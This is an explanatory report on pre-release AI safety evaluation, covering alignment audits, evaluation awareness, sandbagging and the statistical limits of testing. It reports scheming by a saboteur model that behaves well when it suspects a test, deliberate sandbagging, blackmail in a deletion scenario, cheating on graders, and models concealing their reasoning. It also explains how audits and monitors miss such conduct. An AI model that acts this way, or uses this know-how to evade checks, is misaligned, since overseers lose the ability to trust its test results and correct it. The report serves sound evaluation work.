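The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the models as on which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group. Tools that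 read or alter a model's internal activity helped a little with the easiest models, but on average they lowered the success rate for models with the stronger concealment training. An auditing company could therefore badly mislead its customers by quoting its success rate on easy models.

These figures are probably optimistic in some ways. An auditor with ten guesses needs only one to be right, and all 56 models had something to find, so the rates don't reflect false accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually. However, a stronger agent or a human expert might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

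### Anthropic's test of its own audit

A company can also test its pre-release audit by planting flaws in models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, such as by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without that training. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify which versions had been trained to sabotage, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent.

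The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The automated agent's report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained minor misconduct. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The imaginary company should likewise have someone read the worst transcripts, even if the average score looks good.

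One of those transcripts shows why good conduct in a test can be weak evidence. An employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation, and the saboteur refused. An evaluator who scored only the action would have recorded a pass. But in its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later.

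The exercise supports only a limited claim, because three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%. Treutlein and colleagues also had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and they say that their automated agents don't yet investigate subtle underperformance effectively. If a model wrote slightly worse code than it could, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, it might be possible to detect this only by comparing average performance over many tasks. An earlier Anthropic agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found seven of ten planted behaviours, so even tools built for the purpose can be expected to miss some.

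### The dispute over alignment assessments

Developers publish the results of such audits when they release a model, and critics dispute how informative they are. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether the findings in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card would have been any different if the model were deceptive and misaligned. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card.

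In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It said the same about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but disclosed that earlier versions of that model had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak.

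*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reading of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, interprets part of the report's reasoning as an assumption that models are unlikely to misbehave in secret. On that assumption, finding no evidence of misconduct counts as evidence that there is none. This argument is reasonable, because a model that is bad at deceiving would probably leave traces in thousands of transcripts. But it depends on an estimate of how well the model can deceive, and that estimate would be too low if the model underperformed on purpose. The outside reading notes that such sandbagging is inherently hard to detect.

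The argument also requires a way to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines Anthropic's attempt at this. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the network's internal activity suggested that Opus 4.8 was thinking about a grader, though not necessarily exploiting it. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The critic sees no easy way at present to tell whether the signs are accurate, reflect something else, or show real but mostly harmless thinking.

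Anthropic drew some reassurance from finding that Opus 4.8 was bad at following instructions about what to include in its written reasoning. A model that can't control what it writes there should find it hard to disguise its reasoning. The critic replies that this protects only against deliberate disguise, since some reasoning may not be written down even if the model isn't trying to hide it. That seems right, but deliberate disguise is the more dangerous possibility, so evidence against it is still useful.

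### Putting a number on a clean result

The detection rates from planted flaws give a way to answer nostalgebraist's question. Let h be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden goal, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, the chance that a hidden goal remains after a clean result is

h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

Suppose the imaginary company starts with an h of 10%, an invented figure. The detection rates below come from AuditBench, apart from the first row.

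| Audit | Chance of finding a hidden goal | Chance that one remains after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive model would always pass | 0% | 10% |
| Hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Models trained on documents with weaker concealment, best tool | 86.6% | 1.5% |

If a deceptive model would always pass the audit, as nostalgebraist worries, a pass gives the company no evidence that its model is honest. An audit that catches most planted flaws can reduce the risk considerably. But the company doesn't know the detection rate for its own assistant, since a goal that arose in training might be harder to find than any that researchers have planted. It should do the calculation with the lowest rate it considers plausible. Running the same audit again won't help much, because an audit that missed a goal for lack of the right question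 will probably miss it again.

The result also covers only what the auditors searched. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the agent identified three incidents. In August 2026, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. New scenarios can also expose new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of misconduct by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

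A report on a clean audit should therefore name the models, the behaviour the auditors looked for and the known weaknesses of the search. The UK AI Security Institute did this for three Anthropic models. It reported no instances of research sabotage, called the evidence encouraging but initial, and said that the models could still recognise some safety-relevant scenarios as artificial. The imaginary company could add its detection rate: "Our auditors found seven of ten planted flaws and no sign that the assistant misreports orders."

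If the auditors find something, the company will want to retrain the assistant and repeat the audit. As in any assurance evaluation, the company should keep at least one auditing method out of this cycle and use it only on the version it intends to release.

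## Checking whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test

After honesty training, the imaginary company's assistant gave false reports on only 2 of 200 simulated orders. But the supplier in those orders doesn't exist, its website has one page, and the laboratory's mailbox is empty, so a capable model might recognise that it is, or may be, in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If the assistant reports orders differently when it suspects a test, its 1% failure rate may not hold for real customers.

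Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model that thinks its honesty is being graded may behave better than usual, while one that thinks the scenario is fictional may behave worse, since a false report would then hurt nobody. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that capability tests have the same problem. A model that recognises a capability test may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

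### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluators can ask a model whether it is in a test, read its written reasoning, or examine the network's internal activity.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of test recognition by asking models whether transcripts came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided equally between tests and real use, and between chats and agents' work. They asked nine models about each transcript, using five wordings of the question. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

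Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, with 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work. On chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77. Two human reviewers scored 0.81 on chats and 0.996 on agents' work. Models recognised tests from formatting and synthetic web pages, and sometimes named the benchmark. They also mistook many real conversations for tests.

Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models, several of them newer. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The true increase since 2025 is probably larger than the change from 0.83 to 0.89, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 on the newer set.

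Whether a model identifies a task as a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 usually identified tasks from two benchmarks as tests when asked where they came from, but almost never did when asked about the motivation behind them. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. They found that using a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08.

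Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would think of this unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could hide its awareness by giving the wrong answer.

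Reading the chain of thought can reveal that a model suspects a test without suggesting the idea to it. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about grading or monitoring that lies outside the task's scenario. Early in one part of o3's training, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests, compared with 20.6% late in that part. This training aimed only to improve capability and included no alignment tests, so a developer can increase evaluation awareness without trying to.

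A model may recognise a test without writing this down. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason before answering mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of them. When a model does mention a test, the wording can be obscure. OpenAI's researchers found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and they needed extensive manual review to notice.

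A fall in the number of such remarks is hard to interpret too. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to decide whether to falsify a log. Between the late stage of capability training and release, o3's metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about grading. An evaluator who saw only the misconduct figures would probably conclude that the training had worked.

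Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study that instructed 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, depending on the model. Like Anthropic's similar finding about Opus 4.8, this is some evidence against deliberate concealment, but only against the deliberate kind.

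In the third method, researchers train a probe to distinguish tests from real use by the network's internal activity, so the method doesn't depend on what the model says. Li and colleagues report that others have done this successfully with open models. Outside evaluators usually can't use it on closed models because they don't have access to the network. A probe may also react to features common in tests, such as tidy formatting, even if the model hasn't concluded from them that it is being tested.

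The easiest first step for the imaginary company would be to mix 100 simulated orders with 100 real ones and ask the assistant which are which. A score near 0.5 would be fairly reassuring, but a score of 0.9 would mean that the assistant can tell them apart, and the company would then need to find out whether this changes the assistant's behaviour.

### Respecting warnings in tests and in real use

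OpenAI has directly compared how models behave in evaluations and in production. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models working as agents on long tasks. During each task, the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. For example, an agent clearing out old files might find a notice that another team still needs one of the folders.

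Hsu and Arnesen compared a test called "Respecting Warnings" with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the Argentine news outlet Infobae. If models behaved well mainly to impress graders, they should have respected warnings more often in the test.

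The models did notice the test. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But their success depended more on what they thought the test was for:

| What the model took the test to be measuring | Warnings respected |
|---|---|
| Respect for warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resistance to malicious instructions (the opposite) | 22.8% |
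| All attempts | 46.1% |

The second guess counts as the opposite because a well-behaved agent ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. A model that thinks the notice about the folder is a planted instruction will therefore ignore it, delete the files and fail the test, even though it is trying to behave safely.

These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. A model that reads warnings carelessly might be more likely both to misjudge the test and to ignore the warning. So Hsu and Arnesen experimentally varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The success rate rose substantially when the agent was told the test's correct purpose, and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one. A model's belief about the purpose of a test can therefore change how it behaves in it. It is less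 certain that such beliefs explain the whole gap, though the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

The size of the gap also depends on how well the real cases match the test. Hsu and Arnesen looked for real decisions that depended on a comparable distinction, not identical tasks, and according to Infobae they describe the matching as approximate. Suppose a model respects 90% of clear warnings and 30% of ambiguous ones, both in tests and in real use. If half the warnings in the test are ambiguous but only a tenth of those in real use are, the model respects 60% of warnings in the test and 84% in real use. That 24-point gap is well within the range Hsu and Arnesen found, even though the model behaves identically in both settings. Test writers tend to choose difficult cases, so this could explain some of the measured gap. It wouldn't explain the result of the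 experiment, in which the cases stayed the same and only the stated purpose changed.

A developer should compare rates of awareness only when the same grader has read the same kind of case. In its March study, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations, far below the 4.6% to 23.5% in Hsu and Arnesen's real cases. But OpenAI's sample covered ordinary work on different models, and reviewers checked each flagged conversation by hand.

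Even with this bias, the test was useful for comparing models, because OpenAI found that those with better scores still tended to do better in production. This is plausible if much of what the test measures, such as noticing a warning and working out what it applies to, also matters in real work. But there were only six models, and the gap between test and production scores varied by 27 points among them. Suppose one model scores 50% in the test with a gap of 37 points, and another scores 70% with a gap of 10. The first would respect 87% of warnings in real use and the second 80%, reversing their order. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing models when their scores are far apart.

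All six models did better in real use than on the test, but the test could still mislead a developer who uses it to judge interventions. If further training taught every model to guess the test's purpose correctly, the overall score might rise from 46.1% towards 61.3% with no change in how the models treat warnings in real use. To check for this, an evaluator can compare the share of correct guesses before and after the training, and see whether the score also rose among attempts in which the model made no guess.

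### Puzzles, traps and simulations

Google's models also behave differently depending on what they take the situation to be. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* tested Gemini on three sets of scenarios. In one scenario from the first set, a clinic must have complete patient records before an audit, but some data is missing, and the model can either invent it or let the clinic fail. In the second set, the model has 15 tries to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that are wrong 30% of the time, and could cheat by opening the file that holds the answer. In the third set, the model learns that an executive is about to delete it and that he is having an affair.

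An AI grader read Gemini's full reasoning and rated how strongly it treated the scenario as artificial. When it clearly did so, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. But its behaviour varied with the kind of artificial scenario. Gemini behaved better when its reasoning treated the scenario as a safety test or a trap, and worse when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a role-play without real consequences. In the deletion scenario, it sometimes reasoned that blackmail was the solution to the puzzle.

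Google DeepMind claims only an association, and it chose these scenarios because Gemini's results on them were striking. The conclusion still matters for interpreting test results, because Gemini's true rate of misconduct could be higher or lower than the measured one. If awareness of being tested always improved conduct, the true rate would be at least as high as the measured one. The researchers don't think the puzzle explanation excuses the model, since real work can also seem like a puzzle.

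### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can check directly whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by altering the model's awareness of being tested and keeping the scenario the same. In one technique, called steering, they find a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, weaken it while the model works, and see whether the model behaves differently.

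Anthropic used steering to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. Li and colleagues report that the share of test cases in which the model mentioned being tested had risen from 20% to 80% during training. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that steering reduced this share from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misconduct rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The ordinary test had therefore missed some misconduct, although the steered model still behaved well in more than 90% of cases. The true effect could be larger in the runs where some awareness remained.

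Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to its awareness that it is being tested. A sensible control is to change the model's internal activity by the same amount in a random direction. If misconduct rises just as much, damage is the more likely explanation.

Google DeepMind adds that steering is more useful for finding problems than for showing that a model is safe. If a model that passed its tests misbehaves after steering, the developer has found something to investigate. If a model that failed its tests behaves better after steering, this is weak evidence that it is safe, because the developer is using an altered model's good behaviour to excuse the original model's failure.

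OpenAI's work with Apollo Research supports the same causal link in o3. OpenAI says o3's remarks about being in an alignment test influenced how often it misbehaved. This complicates the anti-scheming results because some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness, according to Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

Another experiment added the signs of a test instead of removing them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude on graded tasks, choosing the worst they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for instance, but the researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling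 it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

A developer who had removed every sign of grading from its safety tests would have missed this, so realistic tests are not enough by themselves. The imaginary company's assistant may also be graded in real use, for example when a laboratory scores its work automatically, so the company should run some of its tests with a visible grader.

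### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a capability test could sandbag, which might badly mislead the imaginary company. Without refusal training or the filter, the company's assistant gave useful answers to 150 of 200 questions about dangerous viruses. If the assistant had held back and given useful answers to only 20, the company might have decided it didn't need a biology filter.

OpenAI's March study includes a test that gives a model a reason to do badly. The model is given a set of questions and learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Between the late stage of capability training and release, o3's sandbagging rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of attempts, and its metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The researchers also ran a version in which scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Over the course of capability training, the model's reasoning about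 the evaluation increased significantly only in the version where a high score would block deployment.

A company can borrow this design for its own capability tests. Suppose the assistant answers 60% of the virus questions correctly when told that high scores would block its release, and 75% when told that low scores would. With enough questions to rule out chance, that 15-point difference is good evidence of sandbagging. Equal scores are less informative, because the assistant may not have believed either statement or may underperform for a reason unrelated to release.

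The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a UK AI Security Institute project, couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Prompting failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model by making the kinds of mistakes it would make.

Further training recovered the hidden ability better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

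This last problem matters less for a capability test, because the company wants to know how much help the assistant could give and can use the higher score whatever caused the increase. It should therefore train a copy on some correct answers before testing it on different questions. This method requires correct answers, which may be hard to get for tasks that no human expert can do. The result also doesn't show whether the assistant is deceptive.

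### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes starting some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supporting them with realistic infrastructure. But Anthropic conceded that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. It also said that models may know more than it thinks about how people monitor them, which would make it less confident that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

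The calculation in the previous section used the chance that an audit detects a hidden goal. That chance is lower if the model can tell it is being audited, which makes a clean audit weaker evidence that the model has no hidden goal. Anthropic therefore intends to keep some of its safety arguments independent of realistic tests, including one that relies on monitoring its models in use.

Replaying real conversations avoids having to invent a scenario. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* tested this on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers made their predictions without knowing the outcome. The replays gave informative estimates of how often each model would misbehave after release, and these were better than predictions from real conversations chosen for their difficulty. The models' estimated awareness of being tested was also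 much closer to its level in real use than it was in traditional tests. The method remained informative when the researchers used public collections of chats, so evaluators without access to a company's records could use a version of it.

A replay still contains earlier answers from a different model. Li and colleagues found that this affects how realistic a conversation appears. Every model they tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Replacing up to the last nine messages with the tested model's own did not remove the differences between conversations from different developers' models. An evaluator should start from conversations with an earlier version of the same model where possible.

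A test of an agent needs working tools as well as a believable conversation. If the imaginary company simulates its supplier's website, the stock levels have to fall when the assistant places an order, and the confirmation email has to match the invoice. The company should also measure awareness again for each new model, even if the test hasn't changed, because OpenAI warns that a setting that convinces one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

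Making a test more realistic can also make failures harder to find. Google DeepMind's researchers say it is very hard to get a model to do something worrying without some drama in the scenario, and drama makes the scenario look artificial. Their best examples began with surprising behaviour that people had reported from real use. Even then, most of the misconduct could have had an innocent explanation, such as an ambiguous instruction.

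OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2026, after incidents led it to pause internal use of a model designed for long tasks. It turned the failures it had observed into tests, and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. Developers need this kind of evidence for any realistic test. The main limitation of the approach is that the tests start from failures someone has already noticed.

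The imaginary company can make the same check on its honesty training. It expects the supplier's website to stop responding just after payment about 50 times in 100,000 real orders. In those cases, it can compare what the assistant tells each customer with the supplier's records. If five of the 50 reports are false, the 1% rate from the simulated orders is almost certainly too low for real use, since a true rate of 1% would produce at least five false reports in fewer than one in 1,000 such samples. The company should then look for differences between the real and simulated interruptions before it attributes the higher rate to evaluation awareness. If none of the reports are false, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, so the company should keep counting.

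## How much can be tested before release

A system that gives fifty honest reports in a row could still fail nearly 6% of the time. Any run of clean results leaves some doubt of this kind, which a short formula can quantify.

### What a run of clean tests proves

If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

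(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n tests, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n. A system with a failure rate above that limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 million |
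| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A system that passes 10,000 tests may never fail, but the tests can't reliably distinguish it from one that fails 0.03% of the time. The 0.03% is a limit, not an estimate of how often the system fails. Whether that limit is low enough depends on the harm a failure would cause. The imaginary company might accept three false order reports in 10,000, but not three useful answers about making a virus.

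The formula assumes that the tests are independent, come from the same mix of situations as real use, and are scored without mistakes, but each of these assumptions can be badly wrong.

If the company generates its 10,000 tests from 50 templates and sees no failures, it can't estimate how alike the results within a template are. The cautious choice is to count them as 50 tests, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 5.8%.

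If 1% of real requests include a photograph and none of the tests do, every photograph could cause a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. The limit doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because attackers choose the requests most likely to work.

An AI grader that misses 40% of bad answers raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 3/(0.6 × 10,000), or 0.05%. The increase is modest, but the calculation assumes the grader misses failures at random. If the grader never detects one kind of failure, no number of tests can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

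### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced these limits decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

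Engineers can try to shorten the wait by recording how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

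Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates, because the joint failures might take centuries to appear.

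The same problem affects defence in depth. If the imaginary company's refusal training and biology filter each let through one dangerous request in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives a combined rate of one in 100 million. To check that figure directly, the company would need to run about 300 million tests of the whole system without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For someone with no earlier opinion about the program, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

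t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer can justify more confidence than this only with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept several kinds, but find that each has limits:

| Other evidence | What it can add | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Success of earlier products made the same way | After n successes, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2) | After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of failing, and nobody can measure how similar it is |
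| A model of how the parts work together | Reliability of the whole, calculated from the parts | The model may omit the design fault that matters |
| Mathematical proof | Rules out particular faults | It applies to a description of the product, and may contain errors |
| Small changes to a trusted product | Carries over some of the product's good record | A change can introduce a new fault |

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but usually not nearly enough to meet the most demanding requirements. The last kind is particularly weak for language models, because further training changes the network that produces every answer. If a developer retrains its model after a failure, it can't simply count the tests the old version passed along with the new ones.

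Neither paper shows that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people knew this from the records of many switches in long use, and could not have established it by testing before the switches were released.

Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The imaginary company could similarly require a person to approve any order for a dangerous material, so that safety doesn't depend on the assistant alone.

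Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a conversation may take only seconds. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that faster computers had made much larger tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the scoring can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence testers can collect about it.

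### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

After developers fix the failures found in testing, they need to estimate how often users will encounter kinds of failure that never came up. Under the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose the imaginary company runs 10,000 simulated tasks and finds 40 failures of 20 kinds:

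| Times each kind appeared | Kinds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Six times | 3 | 18 |

The rule gives 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Even if engineers fixed all 20 kinds of failure perfectly, about 0.12% of uses, or 1.2 million in a billion, would still show a failure that testing had missed.

The rule works because each of the 10,000 tests can be treated as if it were the next one. Exactly 12 of them showed a kind of failure that the other 9,999 did not, so the next test, if it comes from the same source, should have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of showing a new kind.

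The mathematics is short. If failure kind i appears with probability pᵢ in each test, the expected chance that the next test shows an unseen kind is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

and the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

These two quantities differ by at most 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

Chance can make the estimate from a single set of tests too high or too low. Treating the 12 as a random count gives a rough range of 0.06% to 0.21%. A guarantee that holds for any mixture of kinds is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces one that puts the true chance within about five percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. The 0.12% is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the company shouldn't present it as a proven limit.

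The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. If the company treats "deleted a customer's folder" and "deleted a customer's database" as one kind, it may have fewer than 12 kinds that appear only once, which would lower the estimate. The company should choose its definition before it counts. One sensible choice is to treat a failure as a new kind if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

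If no kind of error appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. After 10,000 clean tests, for example, the 3/n formula still allows a failure rate of 0.03%. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies the Good–Turing rule to ordinary software, suggests that when a program has shown no errors, testers can instead count kinds of behaviour, such as the different paths the program takes through its code. If any error would appear as a new kind of behaviour, the chance of exposing an error is at most the chance of seeing a new kind of behaviour. The imaginary company could count the different sequences of tools its assistant uses. If 300 sequences appear only once in 10,000 tasks, about 3% of real tasks will involve a sequence that nobody has checked.

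*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appeared too rarely in testing. It estimates how much of a system's use will fall in situations where the amount of data is below a chosen minimum. The company could apply this to its coverage table, since a cell with two tests is almost as uninformative as an empty one.

### Tests that break the Good–Turing rule

The Good–Turing rule assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same source, and repeating prompts violates this assumption. If the company runs 1,000 prompts ten times each, a failure that one prompt reliably causes will appear ten times. Few kinds of failure will then appear exactly once, so the estimated chance of seeing a new kind may be close to zero even though the company has tried only 1,000 situations.

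Adversarial testing can bias the estimate either way. In a bounty programme that pays only for new jailbreaks, participants have no reason to report a known one, so nearly every kind appears only once and the estimate is too high. But if participants keep reusing a trick that works, few kinds appear only once and the estimate is too low. Neither result is good evidence about ordinary users.

The ordinary rule assumes that the chance of finding a particular error stays the same from test to test. That chance rises when a testing program learns from earlier tests where to look. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias and develops corrected estimates for software testing. An AI auditor that changes its approach after each conversation has the same problem.

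Checking the results too often is a subtler mistake. If a company recalculates its 95% limit every evening and stops testing when the limit falls below a target, it will tend to stop after a lucky day. The chance that the limit is wrong can then be well above 5%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. Their method treats testing as a series of bets against the claim that at least a share u of uses would show a new kind of failure. A gambler starts with one unit of money and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. A test that shows no new kind of failure multiplies the money by

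1 + λu

and a test that shows one multiplies it by

1 + λu − λ

If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the gambler's money after every test and reject the claim if the money has grown twentyfold.

With u at 0.1% and the highest stake, the money reaches 20 after about 3,000 tests without a new failure, which matches the 3/n formula. But a single new failure would lose 99.9% of it, so Li, Hays and colleagues spread the money over bets with different stakes and starting times. The bets that start later avoid the losses from the many new failures that testers find at the beginning.

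On records of real work by coding agents, this method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking, and even than an uncorrected one. Li, Hays and colleagues also adapted the method for test tasks that differ from real ones in a known way, and for cheap AI graders that experts check on a sample of cases. Even with these adaptations, a company needs to know what real use will look like, and for a new product it has to guess.

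### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

The formulas so far treat each test as a pass or a fail. Language models allow a finer measurement because the same request can get a different answer each time. A request that is refused once might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures that have not yet happened.

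1. **Collect requests.** The evaluator draws a sample, such as 1,000 requests, from the same source as the requests that users will send.
2. **Measure each request.** The evaluator estimates the elicitation probability by sampling many answers, or calculates the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
3. **Convert the probabilities to scores.** For elicitation probability p, the score is ψ = −ln(−ln p). It rises as p rises.
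4. **Fit a line to the ten highest scores.** If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, the evaluator finds the a and b that best fit ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores.
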